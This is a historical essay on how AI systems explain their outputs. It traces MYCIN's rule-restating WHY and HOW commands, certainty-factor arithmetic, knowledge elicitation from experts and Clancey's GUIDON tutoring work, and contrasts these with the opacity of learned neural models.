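# Explaining expert systems and explaining learned AI models, from the 1970s to 2026

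## Knowledge put in by people and knowledge learned from data

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is an account of why a program produced a particular output. Researchers have worked on explanations since the 1970s, and the difficulty has changed as the programs have changed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that human specialists had stated. They are examples of what the philosopher John Haugeland in 1985 named "Good Old-Fashioned AI" (GOFAI), meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Most of today's systems learn from data instead. Their developers run a training procedure on many examples, which sets the numbers that the system's behaviour depends on.

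The usual form of an explanation also changed. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes explanations of rule-based systems as accounts of the rules applied or of the story behind a decision. According to the paper, the explanation of a learned system is often a second, simpler model that imitates it.

### The two parts of an expert system

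An expert system gives specialist advice by applying stored human knowledge. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* opens a 1984 book on MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. The chapter lists three design aims for expert systems, which are to solve complex problems at an expert's level, to be understandable, and to take in new knowledge easily.

The knowledge base holds the facts and associations of the subject, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the procedure that applies them. Suppose the knowledge base contains two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A, it concludes B and then C. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal. To establish C, it finds the rule that concludes C from B, then the rule that concludes B from A, and then asks the user, "Is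 A true?" The logic is the same in both directions, but in backward chaining every question to the user serves a goal that the program can display.

A small example is PUFF, which Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, presented as new work from his Stanford group. A patient at a San Francisco hospital breathed through a tube attached to an instrument, the instrument measured flows and volumes, and PUFF printed a diagnosis in the form that a referring doctor would expect. All its knowledge of lung disease sat in 55 rules. One of them has four conditions:

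- obstruction of the airways is at least mild;
- the diffusion defect (poor passage of gas from the lungs into the blood) is at least mild;
- total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted figure;
- the share of that capacity left after breathing out exceeds its predicted value by at least 10 points.

If all four conditions hold, the rule concludes that the patient's obstructive disease is of the emphysema type, with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1.

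PUFF also shows how cleanly an expert system's rules could be separated from its inference engine. Its builders reused MYCIN's inference engine and replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs.

### Getting the rules out of experts

Knowledge elicitation is the work of getting experts to state what they know so that someone can write it into a program. PUFF's rules came from one lung physiologist. The engineers and the physiologist went through 100 cases chosen to span the range of disease, which took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook of the day recorded the resulting rules. The group then ran PUFF on 150 new cases, and its diagnoses agreed with the physiologist's in roughly 90 to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on how strict a match the group required.

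*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, describes the routine for refining the rules. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer makes the changes and reruns old cases, and if anything has broken, the two discuss it and start again. Otherwise the expert tries new cases until one goes wrong, and the cycle repeats until a substantial number run without trouble. Some of the earliest users of explanations were therefore the experts who had supplied the knowledge. They had to understand a faulty line of reasoning before correcting the rule behind it, and MYCIN's builders gave it an explanation facility partly for that reason.

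Interviewing an expert can produce a correct rule but lose the reason behind it. In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt recommends that interviewers use a fixed set of prompts, including "Why would you do that?", which turns an assertion into a rule. He prints part of a real session with a geologist who starts with a rock's grain size, because coarse crystals form when rock cools slowly deep in the earth and fine ones form when it cools quickly near the surface. From this Shadbolt extracts the rule "if grain size is large, then rock is plutonic", where "plutonic" means formed at depth. The rule classifies the specimen correctly but leaves out cooling, which is the geologist's whole reason for believing it. If a student asked a program built on this rule why a rock was plutonic, it would answer that the grains were large, and it could not explain the role of cooling unless someone had stored that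 separately.

Another difficulty is that experts can only pass on what they can put into words. Long practice makes a skill automatic, and Shadbolt reports that experts then give replies such as "I don't know how I do that", or make a perfectly good decision and justify it with a spurious reason. Feigenbaum had said much the same of the expert in 1977: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." It is fair to say that an expert system holds knowledge that people can state, but stating it took weeks of work, and the stated reason was not always the real one.

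### How a learned model gets its numbers

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on data. The procedure runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes the error. Then it works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that makes it smaller. In symbols, with *w* for a parameter, *L* for the error and *η* for the step size:

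new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

A very simple model multiplies its input by a single parameter, currently 0.5. For the input 2, the right answer is 3, but the model returns 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to the parameter is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the parameter rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The model now returns 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. The value 0.9 came from this calculation, and the next example will change it again. Nobody chose it or could defend it the way the geologist could defend the rule about grain size.

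Modern systems do this with a great many parameters at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the method, deep learning, as passing data through layers of connected nodes and adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection during training. As it trains, the network forms features, which are patterns in the data that help it reduce its error. In the older approach, a person supplied the features. In an image model, the early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

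### Cats and giraffes, done both ways

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) illustrate the difference with a toy problem in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, an article the French data protection authority published in July 2025. The task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of giraffes.

A researcher using the older approach starts from the common knowledge that giraffes have long necks, and writes a program to measure what proportion of the animal's body the neck takes up. In a set of labelled photographs, this proportion exceeds 30% for 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. The researcher therefore has the program return "giraffe" when the proportion is above 30% and "cat" otherwise. With equal numbers of each animal, this rule would label 96% of those photographs correctly. It labels 93% of new photographs correctly.

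The neck rule is not strictly an expert system, because its threshold came from labelled examples and not from an expert. Berkouk and colleagues would still call it "symbolist" because a person picked the feature. They use the term broadly, for any method in which the designer builds a theory of the subject into the program, even statistical regression.

An example of the learned approach is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, which had 60 million parameters. A network that distinguishes cats from giraffes could be built the same way. The developer would choose how to arrange the network's computations and feed in the photographs as raw pixels, which amount to 150,528 numbers for a colour photograph 224 pixels square. Training would then change the parameters whenever the network gave the wrong label, without anyone programming in anything about necks.

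Suppose someone submits a photograph, gets the answer "giraffe", and asks why. The person could be asking any of three questions, and the two classifiers do not answer them equally well.

| Question | Neck-length rule | Network trained on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | It measured the neck at, say, 42% of the body, compared this with 30%, and returned "giraffe" | It carried out a very long series of multiplications and additions on the pixel values and returned the label with the higher score |
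| Why was that sound? | Giraffes have longer necks than cats, and 30% separated the labelled photographs well | It has a good record on photographs outside the training set |
| What do its internal quantities mean? | The proportion of the body that is neck | Reading the numbers does not tell anyone |

A developer can print every operation the network performed, so in that sense the popular term "black box" is misleading. But according to Berkouk and colleagues, this sequence of operations makes no sense to developers as it stands, because it has no direct relation to their own ideas about the subject.

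This lack of meaning makes it harder to show that the network is sound. The network may have learned to respond to necks, the pattern of the coat, or the grassland behind the animal. If every giraffe in the collection stands on grass, a high score on the test photographs does not show which. The neck rule also has faults, since it depends on a routine that can find a neck in a photograph, and that is most of the work. But a user who suspects a fault knows which part of the rule to check.

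Expert systems did not answer all three questions either. A system can show that it used the geologist's rule, and the rule's terms have plain meanings, but the rule does not include the reason the step is sound. Some numbers in expert systems were also obscure even to the experts. MYCIN used numbers like the 0.9 in PUFF's emphysema rule, and *Knowledge Engineering* records that experts had trouble choosing them for new rules and wanted to see similar rules for comparison. MYCIN's builders had assumed that experts could ignore how the program combined these numbers, which they admit was a mistake.

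### Two gaps between a system and its user

A person may not understand an explanation because they lack the necessary knowledge, or because the system's terms are not human terms. An *educational explanation* addresses the first problem by teaching the user what other people already know and can state. A *translational explanation* addresses the second by restating what a learned model computes in concepts that people understand. Neither name is an established term in the field.

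A doctor who does not see why an enlarged lung capacity points to emphysema needs an educational explanation, which a colleague could provide. Builders noticed early that expert systems could provide some of these explanations too. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that the systems could help novices understand the knowledge inside them and, with small changes, act as tutors. But when a developer finds that a node in a network has the value 3.7, there may be nobody who knows what that value stands for.

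The kind of explanation needed therefore depends on the gap, and only loosely on the kind of program. One person may need both a translation and a lesson. If a researcher established that the node responds to the volume of air left in the lungs after breathing out, that would be a translation, but most patients would still need to be taught why this volume matters.

Translation also assumes that a suitable human concept exists. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that this is always so. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and suspect that even the concepts in the overlap do not match exactly. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a single internal value in a language network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They argue that calling it "sentiment" hides the ways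 in which it probably differs from what people mean by the word, and they would rather coin a new word.

Their paper assumes but does not show that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They also discuss the opposing view, that the gap closes as models grow, and reply that machines that outperform people will widen it. If they are right, some translations will end in a concept that no human yet has, and the user will have to learn it.

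Both kinds of explanation need more than accuracy to succeed. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank telling a rejected applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", which may be a reason for the refusal but does not explain it. On their account, a reason counts as an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and at least approximates the truth. Neither a printout of 60 million parameters nor a list of rules in jargon that the reader cannot follow enables more informed action. The requirement about truth is more contentious. Besold and Uckelman leave open how close the approximation has to be, which matters a good deal when the explanation is a simplified imitation of the model.

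### The claim that expert systems needed little explaining

Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, describes the field's central ideal as representing knowledge explicitly, in facts and rules, where earlier programs had used abstract numbers or algorithms. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that a specialist could read and correct the rules directly, without going through a programmer. Both accounts give some support to the claim that explanation became a serious problem only with learned models, because anyone could read an expert system's rules, but that claim still needs to be tested.

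The same white paper, however, says that this was not enough. There were too many rules, and the way the engine chose among them was opaque, so users needed a synthesis of the many small deductions behind a decision. Preece (2017) describes significant progress on explanation from the 1970s to the early 1990s, but says that researchers did not consider the problem completely solved by the end of that period. Users also did not always see the rules, even when they were readable. In 1977, PUFF printed only its final interpretation, and its builders still had to make it show its reasoning. Rule systems can also become harder to explain as they age. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on French public bodies that could not explain the results of quite simple rule systems, because the code was decades old and each change in the law had added another layer.

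This evidence concerns whether explanation was difficult, not whether users wanted it or did better with it. The builders had firm expectations about both of those questions. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. Checking this would require knowing how often users asked for an explanation and whether their decisions improved when they got one.

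## MYCIN and explanation by restating rules, 1972–1979

MYCIN, the program for which Scott and colleagues made that argument, was intended for hospital doctors who did not specialise in infections, such as a cardiologist whose patient develops a bacterial infection after heart surgery. These doctors may have to start treatment before the laboratory has finished its tests. A specimen can show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the bacteria takes 24 to 48 hours or more. The doctor answered MYCIN's questions at a terminal, and the program inferred the likely organisms and recommended drugs and doses. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

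MYCIN's builders gave two accounts of when they began planning for explanation. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) wrote that they had wanted from the start to avoid a "black box", and that this was perhaps their main reason for choosing symbolic rules over statistics. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 retrospective, the team wrote that explanation was not a primary focus of the original design and that they could no longer recall when anyone first proposed it. The later account better fits the history of the first explanation command, which its author wrote to find bugs.

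### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

Each question MYCIN asked the doctor came from a rule it was trying to apply. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's designers, therefore added a command called RULE, which displayed that rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator and made RULE display the English version. This was MYCIN's only explanation feature in 1973, when the first journal article about it appeared.

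In the same year, Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that the Stanford team later called a landmark. His group had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He had more hope for symbolic AI and named explanation as one of three problems to solve first. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons "in terms that the physician can understand". It should identify each step of a deduction and the facts behind it so that the expert could correct them. Users should also be able to find out easily what information the program contained on a given subject.

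Gorry was writing about experts who improve a program, but the Stanford team thought his argument applied equally to doctors who would only consult it. They saw that RULE did not meet his standard, because it displayed one rule without showing the chain of reasoning that had led there. Randall Davis, who had joined the project as a doctoral student, replaced RULE with the command WHY and added a second, HOW. Both became part of TEIRESIAS, his program for inspecting and extending MYCIN's knowledge base. He describes TEIRESIAS in *Explanation* (1980).

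### From the goal to a question

Both commands depend on how MYCIN searches. A consultation is a single attempt to apply one rule, Rule 092, which Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, calls the goal rule. Its first condition is that the patient has an organism that requires therapy. If its conditions hold, MYCIN lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. At the outset MYCIN has no information about the patient, so it reasons backwards:

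1. Under Rule 090, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease.
2. Five rules bear on whether an organism is significant. Under one of them, Rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body probably is.
3. No rule can infer which part of the body the specimen came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

MYCIN applies its rules through two procedures that call each other. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order. When it lacks a value, it calls FINDOUT, which retrieves every rule that could supply the value and passes each one back to MONITOR. If the value is a laboratory result, FINDOUT asks the doctor first and turns to the rules only if the doctor does not know. If it is a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism is merely a contaminant, FINDOUT tries the rules first.

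MYCIN's search differs from simple backward chaining. When a condition requires that the organism be *E. coli*, MYCIN pursues the broader goal of determining the organism's identity. Davis and colleagues accepted some extra work so that the program would exhaust one topic before moving to the next, as a doctor would expect. MYCIN also tries every rule relevant to a goal unless one gives a certain answer, because most of its rules offer only partial evidence. A conclusion may therefore rest on several rules, and a complete explanation has to name them all.

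### A rule in LISP and in English

The first condition of Rule 009 is written in LISP as `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME tests whether a property has a given value. CNTXT is the organism under discussion, GRAM is its reaction to the Gram stain (a dye that sorts most bacteria into two groups), and GRAMNEG is a negative reaction. MYCIN prints this condition in English as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The rule's other condition is that the organism is a coccus, meaning round. If both conditions hold, MYCIN concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

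SAME is one of the 60 primitives from which the builders composed all the rules. Each primitive has a template with blanks for the things it refers to. The translator fills the blanks with stored phrases, such as "the portal of entry of" an organism, and joins the pieces. The English can be stiff, but nobody has to write it for each rule. If an expert adds a rule made of existing primitives, MYCIN can immediately print it in English.

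Templates also let one part of the program search the rules that another part executes. The primitive CONCLUDE records a conclusion, and its template lists, in order, the organism, the property, the value, the certainty of the premise and the strength of the rule. When a user asks how MYCIN recognises *Neisseria*, the program collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity and keeps those with NEISSERIA in the third position, which holds the value.

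### Climbing and descending the history tree

As the consultation proceeds, MYCIN records its actions in a history tree. Each node holds a goal, together with the question or the rules that MYCIN used to pursue it, and the reason for any rule's failure. If checking a rule raises a new goal, that goal goes below the node that holds the rule. The result is a rule trace, a record of which rules the program applied, in what order and for which goals. Scott and colleagues print part of one, which looks like this in outline:

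- **Identity of the organism.** MYCIN asked question 7. Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded.
  - **Gram stain.** MYCIN asked question 11.
  - **Category of the organism.** Rule 037 succeeded.
    - **Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.** MYCIN asked question 15.

The WHY command moves up this tree, and HOW moves down it. In the published dialogue, the doctor types WHY in reply to MYCIN's question 15. Because WHY could mean several things, MYCIN first prints its interpretation, that the doctor is asking why it matters whether the infection began in hospital. It then names the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal. The rule's conditions are printed in two groups, separating what MYCIN has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow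 with or without oxygen), from what it has not, whether the infection came from the hospital. If it did not, the rule gives evidence of 0.8 that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

When the doctor types WHY again, the answer moves up another level. MYCIN needs the organism's category to find its identity with Rule 003. It has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches known members of its category in a further property, the rule gives evidence of 0.9 for each match. Further WHYs would lead to the top level, the choice of therapy.

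To follow the chain of reasoning down, the doctor types HOW and the number of a line in an earlier answer. When asked how it established that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, with evidence of 0.8. When asked the same about the organism being gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could trace it back to an answer he or she had typed and check whether that answer was right.

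WHY and HOW worked during a consultation. Shortliffe also built a routine to answer questions that users typed after MYCIN had given its advice. He relied on keywords instead of attempting a real analysis of English, as Ken Colby, who was developing the conversational program PARRY at Stanford, had suggested. This worked fairly well with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns because the vocabulary of infectious disease is narrow.

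The routine could also explain why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion. In one example, the user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds that only Rule 033 could have led to that identity. When the user asks about Rule 033, MYCIN replies that the rule requires a round organism, and this one was already known not to be round. A doctor who suspected streptococcus would probably find this more useful than the reasons for concluding *E. coli*.

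### The arithmetic of certainty

The 0.8 in these rules is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Shortliffe works through the calculation for a rule with three conditions: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen). Suppose MYCIN holds these with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. A premise is only as certain as its weakest condition, so its certainty is 0.6. The expert gave the rule a strength of 0.8, and MYCIN multiplies the two:

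0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Had the premise come out at 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have ignored the rule. The builders chose that threshold by experience.

Now suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. If *X* is the existing certainty and *Y* the new one, the combined certainty *Z* is

*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74

The second rule removes half of the doubt that the first one left. Their order doesn't matter, and the total cannot pass 1 however many rules agree. MYCIN counts evidence against a conclusion separately and subtracts it from the evidence for it. In Davis's version of the question about oxygen, one rule supports "facultative" at 0.8 and another opposes it at 0.2, which leaves 0.6.

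A user could see these numbers but would have had some trouble interpreting them. In one consultation the doctor had entered *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised this to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. When asked for its grounds, MYCIN listed each rule beside the running total. The doctor would have had to work backwards through the formula to find that the last rule had contributed about 0.42. Davis also found that the stock phrase for "known, but not with certainty" confused people, so he had TEIRESIAS print the definition with it (at least 0.2 and less than 1.0).

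MYCIN's certainty factors resemble probabilities, but its builders insisted that they were not. They had doctors enter their own uncertainty as a whole number between −10 and 10, partly to discourage the comparison. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*, the scheme became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described its practical and theoretical limitations and recommended belief networks, a similar representation based firmly on probability theory. Because of those limitations, MYCIN could explain its calculation accurately and still give a conclusion more or less certainty than it deserved.

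### Why restating the rules was cheap

Davis and colleagues put the size of MYCIN's explanation program at about 10K, compared with about 50K for the consultation program. It could be so small because it reused the code of the consultation rules. Each rule is a piece of LISP code, and LISP tests the premise by executing it directly. The translator worked from that same code, so the rule on the screen was the rule that had run, and nobody had to build a separate model of MYCIN's behaviour and check how well it matched the system.

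Researchers now use *faithfulness* to mean how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. MYCIN's explanations were largely faithful by construction, and Davis deliberately kept them that way. He ranked accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use, and admits he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow. He resisted because an explanation that hid such behaviour would have been useless for debugging.

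The rules also needed almost no translation for a doctor who knew the subject, because they refer to organisms, cultures and stains, the terms used by the specialists who supplied them. Davis gives this as one reason to expect the rules to be understandable, along with the familiarity of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". He had not tried to prove the claim formally, and it has exceptions. He and his colleagues admit that the purpose of a few rules was unclear to a newcomer even in English. Some premises were also long and awkward because each rule had to state its whole context.

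To make explanation possible, MYCIN's builders had to write the whole system in stylised rules from the start. Davis warned that nobody could add this kind of explanation facility to an existing program. Almost any change to MYCIN's method of search meant rewriting parts of the explanation program.

### Davis's assumption

Davis states the method's assumption that "a recap of program actions can be an effective explanation" if it has the right level of detail. If so, a program needs only to record its actions and play them back. In his chess example, reporting that the program picked the best move explains very little, while listing every transfer of data inside the machine would be complete but would obscure the chess. The recap has to be detailed enough to follow, general enough to be meaningful, and complete enough to account for what the program did.

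For MYCIN, Davis treated the use of one rule as one unit of explanation. This worked unevenly because some rules only state definitions. Rule 140, for example, concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods, which doctors already know. He therefore gave each rule a rough measure of information, −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a certainty factor of 1 and scores zero, so it adds nothing to the length of a reasoning chain. A user could then type "WHY 4" to climb about four-tenths of the way to the top of the chain in one step, and "EXPLAIN" to see the detail that step had skipped. Davis knew the measure was crude, since it gives two rules of equal strength the same score even if the user has known one for years and has never seen the other.

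Restating rules could not account for some of MYCIN's behaviour. The final choice of drugs minimised their number and side effects, but much of it was done in complex LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain. Doctors had been annoyed when MYCIN did not ask the basic questions first, so the builders made it ask them at the start, before any rule required the answers. This left no goal for WHY to cite, and Davis had to write a special reply. Experts and engineers had also ordered the conditions of some rules so that MYCIN would pursue certain matters first. The printed rule showed the order but did not show that anyone had chosen it for that purpose.

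Restating a program's steps has a more serious limit when the program mainly calculates. Davis gave the example of a program that works out the properties of a complex electrical network. Repeating its arithmetic would explain little of the reasoning and "would teach little physics", because the viewer would have to supply the meaning of every number. He was equally doubtful about programs that diagnose using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He could not see what explanation they could give a doctor, at any level of detail, while they were computing probabilities. The same objection applies to the network that sorts cats from giraffes.

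Davis probably overstated the difference between MYCIN and the Bayesian programs. Shortliffe had pointed out that anyone can rewrite a conditional probability as a rule of the form "if the evidence is present, conclude the disease with probability *X*." MYCIN also did a lot of arithmetic, and it did not model how doctors combine evidence. It differed from the Bayesian programs in its chain of intermediate goals, each with a medical name. A doctor could follow the path from the site of the culture to the significance of the organism and on to the need for treatment without following the calculations.

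### What the explanations were for

Looking back in 1984, the MYCIN team gave five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Understanding underlies the rest, because builders must understand a system's knowledge to maintain it, and users must understand it to apply it well. The other aims date back to at least 1977, when the abstract of *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) mentioned credibility, learning by non-experts, checking by experts and the testing of new rules.

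Davis demonstrates debugging with a case for which he had deliberately removed a rule. MYCIN names *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert types HOW and learns that two rules might have determined the category but failed. One required a hospital-acquired infection, which this was not. The other applied to meningitis in very young infants, and the patient was a man of 34. The expert has learned about a gap in MYCIN's rules, not about medicine, and starts to dictate a new rule to fill it.

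Acceptance and persuasion concern the doctor who must decide whether to act. The team expected people to trust a system's new conclusions if they had followed its reasoning on several test cases and found it sensible, and later tested this in part by surveying physicians. The team also wanted explanations because doctors are morally and legally responsible for treatment, and so must understand the grounds for a recommendation before adopting it, whether or not they trust the system. A doctor who already knows the medicine can use a rule as a reminder and check it against the patient.

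Restated rules worked least well for education, the only one of the five that requires the user to learn new medical knowledge. Davis describes a user who learns from WHY that a gram-negative, facultative rod caught in hospital suggests *Pseudomonas*, and then wants to know why that is true. The reason is that certain bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN did not store that fact, just as the geologist's rule left out cooling. William Clancey, who was working on a tutoring program called GUIDON, wrote about this missing knowledge in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

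## Why restated rules did not teach, 1979–1992

By early 1979, Clancey had a tutoring program called GUIDON running. It took a medical student through a case that MYCIN had already solved, and it taught from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his article on the epistemology of rules, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. Experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could print any of them in English, so a tutoring program should have been able to pass the experts' knowledge on to students.

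GUIDON's teaching half worked fairly well, and the trouble lay in the rules it had to teach. About 200 tutoring rules determined when to offer a fact, ask a question or sum up, and none of them contained medical knowledge. When Clancey replaced MYCIN's rules with those of SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis, he needed only about an hour to get GUIDON discussing the shape of a floor section.

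### A reasonable answer marked wrong

*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the session that changed Clancey's mind. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this conclusion, even though one of MYCIN's rules makes *Neisseria* a candidate in patients between 15 and 55.

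MYCIN had not yet established that rule's other conditions. It tests for infection, then meningitis, then bacterial meningitis, before it tests for particular bacteria. At this stage it had concluded nothing about *Neisseria*, so GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. The student had probably thought of meningitis from a few early facts and then used the patient's age to guess the organism.

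GUIDON also could not tell which condition in a rule was the evidence. Another of MYCIN's rules suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Age appears in that rule only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The two rules state the age condition in the same form, so a student reading them in English could not tell that age is medical evidence in one and only prevents an unnecessary question in the other.

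### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had run into a version of this problem soon after he joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight (under seven in some of his accounts). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

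The reason has three steps, and MYCIN contained none of them:

1. In a young child the drug binds in growing bones and teeth, through a chemical process called chelation.
2. This discolours the permanent teeth.
3. People do not want blackened teeth, so a doctor should avoid the drug.

MYCIN could prescribe correctly without these steps, because they are the same for every child and only the age varies. A student needs them because they make the rule easier to remember and show when to break it. If a child has a potentially fatal infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, discoloured teeth are an acceptable harm, but a doctor who had learned only the rule would withhold the drug.

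Giving the reason for a rule raises the question of where to stop. An account of chelation could go on to explain which molecules bind and under what conditions, and would soon reach the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already have. Most are content to hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they know why that is unwelcome. How far to go therefore depends on the hearer's knowledge and purpose.

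A false explanation can still help a student remember a rule. Medical students have long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but Clancey still thought it was a useful memory aid.

### Four grounds for a rule

Around 1980 Clancey went through MYCIN's 400 or so rules looking for the *justification* of each, and found four kinds. A justification is the reason a rule is sound, as distinct from a record that MYCIN had used it.

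| Kind of justification | What the rule rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
| Cause | A process that links the condition to the conclusion | Tetracycline discolours a young child's teeth, so do not prescribe it |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
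| Domain fact | A definition in medicine | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed in the gut was not adequately administered |

Clancey thought that when a rule rests on a definition, a class property or common knowledge, it is enough to tell the student so. Causal rules need much more explanation, because the student may know nothing of the process behind them. Doctors do not always understand that process either. Some causal rules rest on a well-understood mechanism, others on a complication for which the direction of causation is known but the conditions are not, and others only on a correlation. No teacher could explain the mechanism behind a rule of the last kind, however well the program stored its knowledge.

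### What the steroids rule leaves out

Clancey's main example is Rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. It has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If they all hold, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. To understand it and know when to use it, a student needs three things that the rule does not contain:

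- **Support** is the justification. Steroids weaken the immune response, which exposes the patient to bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.
- **Structure** is the way the facts are classified. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria belong to a group, the gram-negative rods, that counts as an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis.
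- **Strategy** is the plan that brings the rule to mind. A doctor looks for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses, and weakened defences are one of these.

The conditions are also ordered from the general (meningitis) to the particular (bacterial meningitis), a strategy that WHY could not explain.

The order of the rules had no medical basis. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had typed them in. It therefore asked about alcohol (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). In one consultation it asked about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infection, two throat and ear diseases, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both bore on *Diplococcus*, but three unrelated questions came between them. If a student had asked why one question came before another, the accurate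 answer would often have been that its rule had a lower number, which would have taught the student nothing about diagnosis.

### Experts who could not say why

The doctors knew some of the missing reasons for strategy and structure, which the engineers had failed to write down. Even so, it took many hours with the original authors to work out what each condition was for. The doctors often did not know the support for a rule. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they found that the physicians "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Other answers came so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not steps the doctor consciously took when using the rule.

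Clancey gives no count of how often this happened, so the finding rests on one project's experience. It agrees with Shadbolt's reports of experts who could not describe their own skill, but goes further, because these experts had managed to state the rule. Clancey concluded that most of the rules were habits of thought that had worked on ordinary cases, not summaries of longer arguments the experts had once worked through. The expert might have forgotten the causal theory behind them or never have learned it.

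This suggests that knowledge taken from an expert may not come with its own explanation. A pharmacologist can state the reason for the tetracycline rule, but the person who supplied the rule may not know it. Whoever builds a teaching program has to collect the reasons separately, from textbooks or other specialists.

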